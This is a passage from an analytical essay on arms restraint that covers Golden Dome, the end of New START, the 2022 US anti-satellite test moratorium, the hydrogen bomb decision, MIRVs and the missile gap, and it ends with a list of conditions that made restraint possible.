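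It is uncertain how much of this the withdrawal caused. Putin had an interest in blaming Washington, and Soviet engineers began work on gliders in the 1980s in response to SDI, while the treaty was still in force. China was never a party to the treaty, and may also fear that accurate conventional weapons could destroy its missiles. Still, a country has little reason to build missiles that evade defences unless it expects to face those defences. The withdrawal probably did not start these programmes on its own, but it removed the best assurance that American defences would stay small.

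### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a defence of the United States against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is meant to protect the whole country and include interceptors in space, both of which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be finished within three years, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

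The most disputed part is a fleet of satellites that would ram enemy missiles while their engines were still burning. SDI's managers had a similar plan, called Brilliant Pebbles, around 1990. Hitting a missile during its ascent avoids having to tell warheads from decoys, but the engines burn for only a few minutes. As with bombs in orbit, nearly all the satellites would be out of range at any moment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) examines how many satellites different threats would require.

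The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares independent estimates for Congress, put the cost of a system that met Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Acquisition made up just over $1 trillion, about 70 per cent of it for space-based interceptors. *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the CBO's design needed 7,800 satellites to stop up to ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. That is 780 satellites and roughly $70 billion for each missile, although the same satellites would also work against hypersonic gliders. A rival could exceed the interceptors' designed capacity by launching an eleventh missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the CBO's conclusion that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system and land some missiles.

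The Pentagon has disputed the estimate but refused to brief the CBO on its own design. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects to spend $185 billion over ten years. He gave the first public details on 17 September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing defences to protect against attacks by "rogue" states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, will add new technologies. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

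These priorities are much narrower than Trump's order, and should worry Russia and China less. Protecting leaders from a surprise attack could even be stabilizing, since it makes American retaliation more certain. In 1970 a White House aide made a similar case for a defence site at Washington, which he thought would give leaders time to issue orders and move to safety. But Lamb and Grego argue that rivals will plan against the programme's stated ambition and budget, and expect them to respond with more warheads, gliders, fractional orbital weapons and anti-satellite weapons. They also think that interceptors designed to hit missiles minutes after launch would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to error. The narrower aims may not reassure Moscow or Beijing while the Pentagon keeps developing interceptors for space.

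Congress may limit Golden Dome, as it limited Safeguard. In 2025 it provided $24 billion for missile defence on top of the regular budget, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. Trump asked for a further $18 billion to fund Golden Dome in 2027, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September 2026 that Congress was unlikely to pass the bill containing the money. Guetlein had already warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

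### The end of New START

The ABM Treaty's supporters hoped that limits on defences would make limits on offensive weapons possible. The last of those offensive limits ended on 5 February 2026, when New START expired. The United States and Russia had signed that treaty in 2010, and it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep informally to New START's main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a good idea but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" one. American officials want it to include Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and to address China's growing arsenal. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister,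 Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. This restraint has no treaty behind it and lacks the inspections that New START provided for until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

Both countries could expand their arsenals quickly by putting more warheads on missiles they already have. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, told senators that Russia could move ahead in such a race if the United States began one. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

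On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That morning Trump had told Fox News that China would stop building nuclear weapons only if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing". But Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

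## Giving up a test but keeping the weapon: anti-satellite missiles, 2022

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would stop destroying satellites in missile tests. No treaty required this, and no rival offered anything in return. The pledge applied only to tests, and the United States kept every missile that could destroy a satellite, including the interceptors it had installed in Alaska and California after leaving the ABM Treaty.

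Anti-satellite weapons are destabilizing because governments use satellites to detect missile launches and to pass orders to their nuclear forces. A government that suddenly lost those satellites in a crisis might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. Anti-satellite missiles are very hard to limit because an interceptor looks the same whether its crew plans to fire it at a warhead or a satellite. A test that destroys a satellite is much easier to identify because it leaves a cloud of debris that radars in several countries can track.

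### How the missile works and what it leaves behind

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile is launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and carries a small "kill vehicle" into space. As Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) explains, the kill vehicle separates from its rocket, finds the satellite with its own sensors and steers into its path. It needs no explosive because a satellite in low orbit moves at more than seven kilometres a second, fast enough for the collision to break it apart.

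Missile-defence interceptors work in almost the same way as anti-satellite missiles, and a satellite is often the easier target because it follows a predictable path and releases no decoys. A missile can usually lift its payload to about half its maximum range, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), so one with a range of 2,000 kilometres could reach a satellite 1,000 kilometres up. In 2008 the US Navy prepared three ship-based SM-3 interceptors for use against a satellite, with what officials called a "one-time software modification". The Secure World Foundation points out that a rival cannot verify whether other SM-3s have had the same change.

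The kill vehicle never reaches orbital speed, so its fragments mostly fall back to Earth. Many of the satellite's fragments stay in orbit, because the satellite was already there, and spread around the planet on slightly different paths. A one-kilogram piece that hits something at ten kilometres a second releases about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. At around 250 kilometres, the thin upper air drags most debris down within weeks or months, but above 800 kilometres debris can stay up for decades.

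A country that destroys a satellite in a test can't keep the debris away from its own spacecraft. When Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite in November 2021, the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their capsules for about a day. The station had to change course twice in 2022 to avoid debris from the test. U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces on the first day and predicted hundreds of thousands of smaller ones.

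In each of these five cases, a country destroyed one of its own satellites.

| Year | Country and target | Altitude | Tracked pieces | Still in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | United States, a scientific satellite | 555 km | 285 | None by November 2022 |
| 2007 | China, an old weather satellite | About 865 km | More than 3,500 | More than 2,500 in January 2025 |
| 2008 | United States, a failed spy satellite | 240–270 km | 174 | None by November 2022 |
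| 2019 | India, a target satellite | About 300 km | More than 100 | Between 1 and 11 in 2022 |
| 2021 | Russia, an old Soviet satellite | About 480 km | More than 1,800 | 1,225 after almost a year |

The range for India reflects two different counts. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, found one trackable piece left in orbit in April 2022, while *U.S.-Led ASAT Test Moratorium Gains Ground*, an article from that November, gives 11. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 remain in orbit. Most of the remaining pieces must come from the Chinese test, so most of the Russian debris has probably fallen by now.

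The United States did not call the 2008 interception a weapons test. Officials said the satellite was out of control and carried hydrazine, a toxic fuel that could have harmed people on the ground. Others saw the interception as a reply to China's test the year before.

### Cold War attempts to limit the tests

Both superpowers had anti-satellite weapons long before these tests. From 1964 the United States tested Program 437, a missile based on Johnston Island with a 1.4-megaton nuclear warhead, the same yield as Starfish Prime. The warhead could probably destroy a satellite eight kilometres away, so crews could test the system by firing an unarmed missile past a spent rocket or other space junk. They did this about ten times without destroying anything, and the missile stayed in service until the early 1970s. The Soviet weapon was a satellite that manoeuvred close to its target and exploded.

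Jimmy Carter's administration held three rounds of talks with Moscow on limiting anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. The two sides could not agree on what to cover. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to give up the interceptor it already had, and Soviet negotiators wanted limits on the American space shuttle, which they suspected could seize satellites. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any chance of resuming the talks soon. New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* notes that societies have come to depend much more on satellites in the four decades since the talks broke down.

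In August 1983, five months after Ronald Reagan proposed his missile shield, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov said his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as others refrained. Reagan did not reciprocate. The US Air Force was developing a missile that an F-15 fighter could launch in a steep climb, and on 13 September 1985 it used one to destroy the scientific satellite Solwind.

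Later that year Congress barred further tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from such tests. The Air Force aimed its two remaining test flights, in 1986, at stars. Reagan threatened that year to veto a bill that kept the ban, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 article on turning the American pledge into law. His administration cancelled the missile in 1988 for budgetary, technical and political reasons. The Air Force had planned to deploy 112 missiles but received 15. The ban on realistic tests probably contributed to the cancellation, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the programme's other problems.

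### What the pledge says

American military policy was already moving toward a pledge before Russia's test. In July 2021 the secretary of defence, Lloyd Austin, told his department to limit the long-lived debris it created in space. After the Russian test in November, Harris asked officials to propose rules of behaviour for military activity in space, and the moratorium was the first result.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) states a US commitment "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" and expresses the hope that this will become an international norm.

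Almost every word of the commitment narrows it. Because it covers only "destructive" tests, the United States may still fire an anti-satellite missile at an empty point in space, as Russia did with its Nudol missile before 2021. "Direct-ascent" excludes weapons that are already in orbit. Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* notes that the United States could apparently still destroy a satellite with another satellite. The wording also would not cover the nuclear weapon that Russia is alleged to be developing. "Testing" leaves the United States free to develop the missiles, keep them and use them in a war. The pledge does not mention jamming, lasers or cyberattacks, which can disable a satellite without breaking it up.

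This narrow wording also avoided an old American objection. Kimball (2022), in *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, explains that the United States had long been wary of binding limits on anti-satellite weapons, partly because they might restrict its missile defences. A rule against destroying satellites in tests does not stop it from testing interceptors against missiles.

### Why it cost the United States little

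The United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and Panda and Silverstein say the pledge largely codified existing policy. The country has no acknowledged missile built to destroy satellites, but *US Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Brett, 2026) describes the ability as latent in the interceptors it already operates.

Such a missile is also a poor weapon for a country that depends heavily on space. Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue*, a briefing for American officials, reports that the Pentagon strongly supported the moratorium because debris interferes with its own satellites. The briefing adds that everyone would know at once who had fired the missile, and that destroying one satellite achieves less as countries move to networks of hundreds or thousands of satellites. Jamming is easier to deny and leaves no debris. In current wars, countries have used only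 non-destructive methods against satellites.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that missile-defence tests already show that the equipment works, because hitting a missile is harder than hitting a satellite. In its view, the United States would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt an enemy's satellites in wartime. Military planners therefore have good reason to rely on the weapon even though no one may test it realistically. But this also means that the moratorium does very little to reduce the threat to anyone's satellites, and its main benefit is less debris.

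### The votes and the countries that joined

That autumn, the United States proposed a United Nations resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 154 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions.

- Against: Belarus, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria.
- Abstaining: India, Laos, Madagascar, Pakistan, Serbia, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Togo, Uganda and Zimbabwe.

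The full General Assembly adopted it on 7 December 2022 as resolution 77/41. SpaceNews reported the vote as 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia again voted against it, and India again abstained. Of the four countries that had destroyed a satellite this way, only the United States voted in favour.

Voting for the resolution does not commit a country to anything, and far fewer governments have made the pledge themselves. Canada was the first to follow the United States, in May 2022. New Zealand joined in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October (Bugos, *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). Switzerland and Australia came next. Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) counted 37 states by October 2023. The U.S. delegation to COPUOS, the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, gave a total of 38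 in 2024, and it was still 38 in January 2025. The Lowy Institute still wrote of "about three dozen" in October 2026. The number of states making the pledge has therefore almost stopped growing, at about a quarter of the number that voted for the resolution.

### Whether it restrained anyone

China objected that the United States was not "giving anything up". The Ploughshares Monitor's *Ready for lift-off* (2022) reports Russia's complaint that "certain states won't have a shield while others still have a sword". Both argued that countries which had already shown their missiles worked were trying to stop others from doing the same, and that the moratorium did not restrict the weapons. India defended its 2019 test as responsible.

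The complaint about discrimination is weak coming from Russia and China, which had shown that their missiles work too. It is also weak because a newcomer could still build such a missile and test it without hitting anything. The other complaint is much stronger, because most of the countries that joined have no such missile and no evident wish for one. Japan is a partial exception, since its navy has SM-3 interceptors, but it had shown no interest in firing them at satellites. Three of the four countries that have destroyed satellites have not joined.

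Russia and China prefer a treaty against weapons in orbit, which would block the interceptors planned for Golden Dome. The United States prefers rules of behaviour, starting with one against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which Russia and China have both conducted. The Lowy Institute concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values. American diplomacy probably made the disagreement harder to resolve. In 2022 the White House named the Russian and Chinese tests but not the American or Indian ones, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks such selective blame deepens the divisions at the UN.

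Supporters reply that a norm can matter even if the first countries to accept it had no plans to break it. Before 2022, governments mostly tolerated these tests if the debris did not last long, a standard so vague that India could say its test met it. The new rule is simple, and The Ploughshares Monitor notes that governments and private companies can use their own tracking data to check compliance. The next country to destroy a satellite in a test will defy a resolution that 155 states supported, and will not be able to hide it. The consequences would be mainly diplomatic. They might matter more to India, which abstained, than to Russia, which tested in 2021 even though its own cosmonauts were in orbit.

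No destructive direct-ascent test has been reported since Russia's. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), the record of a May panel at a Washington research institute, lists only the same four countries as having run destructive tests.

Five years without a test is weak evidence that the norm works, however, because these tests were always rare. Four took place between January 2007 and November 2021, an average of one every 3.7 years. If tests happen at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 4.6 years after the pledge is e^(−4.6/3.7), or about 29 per cent, even if the pledge changed nothing. If we count from 1985 instead, the average gap is about seven years and the chance is over half. Russia and China have also had less reason to repeat a test that already succeeded.

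### The pledge under Trump

The Trump administration appears to have neither withdrawn the pledge nor publicly reaffirmed it. In July 2026 an American delegate told a UN working group that the United States preferred voluntary rules for military activity in space and considered technology bans unworkable. According to the Lowy Institute, the delegate's seven proposals for responsible behaviour did not include the moratorium. A Pentagon official had warned Congress in May 2025 against "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards that constrain our freedom of action".

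No law prevents a president from dropping the pledge. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions supporting the UN vote in December 2022, but these lapsed when that Congress ended, and nobody seems to have introduced a bill to make the pledge binding. The Lowy Institute argues that the pledge would be the easiest space rule to write into law. Lawyers struggle to define a space weapon, because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it, but they could easily define a missile test that destroys an object in orbit.

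Meanwhile the competition has moved to weapons the pledge does not cover. On 14 September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons", its first public admission of weapons in space. He did not say what they do. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) notes that they might be physical interceptors or electronic or cyber weapons.

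In October China fired a weapon from a satellite, apparently at a missile launched from Earth. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said its "brazenness" surprised him, and AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026) calls it the first Chinese test of its kind. It is unclear whether the weapon hit anything. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, cite a Reuters report that the test left no debris field dangerous to other spacecraft. The American pledge would not have prohibited this test even if China had signed it.

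When asked about it on 1 December, Trump said, "We test weapons in space." Four days later, Meink confirmed that the United States had done so, but did not say which weapons it had tested. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander* (Altman, 2026) quotes Meink as saying that the United States and its allies had held back on space weapons to discourage others from building them. Given the pace of Chinese testing, he now thought it "irresponsible" not to prepare a defence. The American tests would break the 2022 pledge only if a missile launched from Earth had destroyed something in orbit, and nobody has reported that.

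The Federation of American Scientists proposes extending the moratorium to every test that creates debris, including tests of weapons already in orbit. That would close the most obvious gap in the 2022 wording, but it would still allow a test like China's if the reports about its debris are right.

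## Weapons the rivals did not forgo: the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads

In all four cases of restraint, someone senior thought the weapon a poor one, the governments distrusted each other, and no government gained a right to inspect its rival's weapons. Low opinion of a weapon cannot fully explain the restraint, because in 1949 some of the most eminent scientists advising the US government thought the hydrogen bomb a poor weapon, and the United States built it anyway. Any explanation of why rivals gave up some weapons therefore also has to account for the ones they built.

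*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Coe and Vaynman, compares two proposals to cap missiles, one that failed and one that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers, with inspectors to check. Moscow refused to admit them, and American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors either. In 1972 the two governments agreed to a similar freeze alongside the ABM Treaty, because satellites could by then count missile silos and submarines. The freeze capped launchers rather than missiles because satellites could not reliably count missiles.

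Even this comparison is imperfect, because better satellites were not the only change between 1964 and 1972. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1972 it had caught up in numbers of long-range missiles.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and designers can keep adding more, so the size of the explosion is limited only by the weight an aircraft or ship can carry. Americans called this bomb the "Super", and in 1949 nobody knew how to build one.

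On 23 September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb, a test Moscow had not disclosed. Holloway (1996) credits the discovery to a long-range detection system that Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed the government to set up. On 5 October Strauss urged his fellow commissioners to begin an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, comparable if necessary to the wartime atomic project. They referred the question to their scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

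In its report of 30 October, the committee recommended studying how to produce more fission material and working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse giving it high priority. A Super would devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would extend what they called "the policy of exterminating civilian populations". They saw no chance that smaller versions would be an economical alternative to fission bombs.

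Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from making one, and that if Moscow did build and use one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" in reply. They also hoped the American example would help limit war. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see why the Soviet Union would follow that example. According to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, neither Conant nor Oppenheimer ever gave a solid reason.

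In a separate annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from outside. The committee had found that only a full test would show whether a design worked. A government could therefore cheat in its laboratories, but it could not get a weapon it trusted without a test that others would probably detect. The United States would still have its atomic bombs for retaliation.

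### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. Their chairman sent Truman the arguments of both sides in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). The minority, Strauss and Gordon Dean, suggested secretly approaching Moscow about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and developing the bomb if that failed. All five accepted that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test.

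The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defence that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. They added that an American renunciation "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the United States should never unilaterally give up a weapon its enemy could be expected to possess. He doubted that "a government of atheists" would hold back on moral grounds, or that the Kremlin would believe an American promise. He also argued that if Washington reversed its renunciation during a tense period, Moscow might take that as a sign of hostile intent.

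These are good arguments against the unconditional promise that Oppenheimer and Conant wanted, but they are weaker against a mutual pledge, which would have released the United States as soon as it detected a Soviet test.

Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting with Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defence. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said there was no choice. Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, told the public only that work would continue on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

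Lilienthal's memorandum mentioned both the conditional pledge and the secret approach, but officials never worked either into a proposal. The claim in the New York Review of Books essay that nobody presented Truman with an option between renouncing the bomb and building it as fast as possible is therefore slightly too strong. Fermi and Rabi, who had suggested the pledge, respected the secrecy rules and did not lobby for it. Oppenheimer told the diplomat George Kennan that any plan for international control looser than the existing American one would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time.

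### Whether a pledge could have held

The Soviet Union had started work on a hydrogen bomb well before Truman's decision. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of an American design for the Super. Stalin received a translation the next month. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Soviet leaders took it as evidence of possible major American advances and on 10 June ordered research on a hydrogen bomb. That autumn the young physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and deuterium, which became known as the Layer Cake.

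Truman's announcement sped up the Soviet work. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that a senior Soviet committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of the announcement, and that a new decree followed on 26 February. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a Layer Cake bomb in 1953 and what Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* calls the "full-blown bomb" in 1955.

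Truman was therefore right about what the Russians could do, but the American work that alarmed Moscow in 1948 was a modest theoretical effort on a design that turned out not to work.

Stalin would almost certainly have pursued the hydrogen bomb even if the United States had unconditionally renounced it. In *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, extracts published by the American Institute of Physics, Sakharov recalls his group's "inner certainty that this work was indispensable". He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

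The mutual pledge had better prospects, because cheating would have gained the Soviet Union little. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' tests and concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet test, it would have had time to catch up while its far larger stock of fission bombs protected it. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged the committee's advice basically correct. The essay in The New York Review of Books accepts York's technical case but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage of holding back alone if the Soviet Union had then tested first.

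Defining the forbidden weapon would also have been difficult. Oppenheimer's committee strongly supported "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes a fission bomb more efficient, and the United States planned to test one in 1951. The Layer Cake got most of its energy from fission, so Moscow could have called it an improved atomic bomb. A workable pledge would have needed a limit on fusion, and each side would have had to measure the fusion in the other's tests from traces in the air.

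Stalin would probably have refused the pledge or broken it. But the United States would have lost little by offering it, since theoretical work could have continued while it waited for an answer. The opportunity ended with the test of November 1952, four months before Stalin died. Earlier that year Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during World War II, tried to persuade Acheson that the test would end it, but nobody asked Truman to delay the test for an agreement.

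### Multiple warheads, 1968–1975

A *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle*, or MIRV, lets one missile attack several targets. After the main rocket burns out, a small final stage called a "bus" carries the warheads through space, adjusting its course before it releases each one. Some earlier missiles carried several warheads but could only scatter them around a single target.

The main official argument for MIRVs was that they could overwhelm a Soviet missile defence more cheaply than extra missiles could. Burr describes how MIRVs contributed to the cycle of building missiles and interceptors that the ABM Treaty was meant to stop.

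MIRVs also make striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has a 60 per cent chance of destroying it. Two warheads aimed at the same silo then have an 84 per cent chance.

| Result of a first strike | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
| Silos it attacks | 500 | 1,000 |
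| Silos it destroys | 420 | 840 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 333 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 580 | 160 |

An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys its rival's. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker destroys more missiles than it uses, even though neither side has added any. Real forces were less vulnerable than this, because submarines at sea would survive and the early American MIRVs were not accurate enough to destroy most hardened silos.

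The United States first flight-tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. In 1969 Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, called for both sides to stop the tests before they were complete. Some agencies in Nixon's government were interested in a ban, but Burr shows that in May Henry Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads for retaliation. On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a broader resolution, which urged Nixon to propose that both countries suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. The resolution was not binding, and that June the air force began installing Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each.

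The two governments did discuss a ban at the arms talks in Vienna that spring, but their proposals were incompatible.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the rival's territory | Required | Refused |

Each proposal favoured the side that made it. The United States had done much of its testing and the Soviet Union had not begun, so a test ban would have preserved an American lead. The Soviet proposal would have let Moscow catch up, and it relied on a production ban that nobody could check without entering factories.

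The American demand for inspectors was also awkward for Washington. Coe and Vaynman quote officials who had warned in 1964 that inspecting re-entry vehicles "might disclose sensitive U.S. information" about warheads and the devices that help them get past defences.

The failure to agree on a test ban mattered because once a country had finished testing, its rival could no longer count the warheads on its missiles from outside. Radars and ships can track warheads as they separate during a flight test, but a silo looks the same from orbit whether its missile carries one warhead or three. The SALT II treaty of 1979 therefore counted every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as carrying them.

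The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides could keep adding warheads to their permitted missiles. The Soviet Union flew its first MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975. Between 1970 and 1980, American strategic warheads rose from about 4,000 to more than 9,000, and Soviet ones from under 2,000 to about 6,000. The largest Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than the American Minuteman, and by the late 1970s American officials feared a Soviet first strike on their missile silos.

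In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970. By then the ABM Treaty had removed the main official reason for MIRVs, and the Soviet Union was about to have them too. His regret is good evidence that the policy turned out badly for the United States, but it does not show that Moscow would have accepted a ban in 1970.

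### The missile gap, 1957–1961

A decade earlier, the Soviet Union had held back on a major weapon without the United States noticing. In August 1957 it flew the first ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a similar rocket. That November a panel of outside experts warned President Dwight Eisenhower that the United States was falling dangerously behind. Intelligence agencies then predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

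In fact Khrushchev had built only a handful of ICBMs. The first Soviet model was huge, slow to fuel and expensive to base, and he preferred to wait for better ones. The Soviet Union could have built many more, so this counts as restraint, but the missile's faults explain it better than any wish for stability.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and sped up American missile programmes soon after taking office. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, remembered the true figure as four missiles, against about 40 American ones.

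The build-up continued after the gap had disappeared. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. The programmes had strong support in Congress, and the air force had wanted several thousand Minutemen. The Soviet Union began its own large build-up in the 1960s and passed the United States in ICBMs around the end of the decade. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence who had overseen most of the American expansion, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He was partly defending his own record, but the published estimates support his claim.

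A rival does not respond to restraint it cannot see, and Khrushchev made matters worse by hiding his. Soviet scientists likewise failed to recognise American restraint when they thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a hoax. However, better information in 1961 did not reverse programmes that already had money and supporters, so a rival may need to see restraint before it commits to a response.

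### What differed from the successes

The hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads (MIRVs) differed from orbital bombs and biological weapons most clearly in their higher expected military value. The Joint Chiefs wanted the hydrogen bomb and saw MIRVs as a cheap way to multiply their forces, whereas their chairman barely defended biological weapons in 1969. High expected value did not always prevent restraint. Missile defence also had powerful supporters, but Congress was unwilling to pay for a full system.

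When a test was the last step a rival could see, it mattered whether a ban came before or after testing. A ban on MIRVs would have been fairly easy to check before 1968 and very hard by the early 1970s. Testing was less of an obstacle to limiting missile defences, because rivals could also see the large radars that a national defence needed.

By 1970, MIRVs were a bad candidate for restraint because the armed services valued them, American testing was well advanced, and satellite photographs could not show what was inside a missile's nose cone. The hydrogen bomb was a better candidate in January 1950, when nobody had tested one and both governments could probably have detected a test. The main obstacles to forgoing it were that military leaders valued it and that Truman's and Stalin's governments distrusted each other.

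## What made restraint possible

The four cases of restraint and the two main failures, the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads (MIRVs), suggest seven conditions that might explain why rivals give up some weapons but build others.

1. Low value: the armed services expect little from the weapon, or already have something that does the same job.
2. Danger to the owner: the weapon can harm the country that holds or tests it.
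3. Safety against cheating: the rival would see a violation in time to respond, or the violation would not matter.
4. Weak supporters: the people who want the weapon cannot get the money or the decision they need.
5. Early timing: neither side has deployed the weapon yet.
6. Favourable terms: each side expects to do better with the agreement than without it.
7. Open fields: the rivals can go on competing in other ways.

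The table applies these conditions to the six cases. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Condition | Orbital bombs | Biological weapons | Missile defence | Anti-satellite tests | Hydrogen bomb | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Banned | US gave them up | Limited | US stopped | Built | Built |
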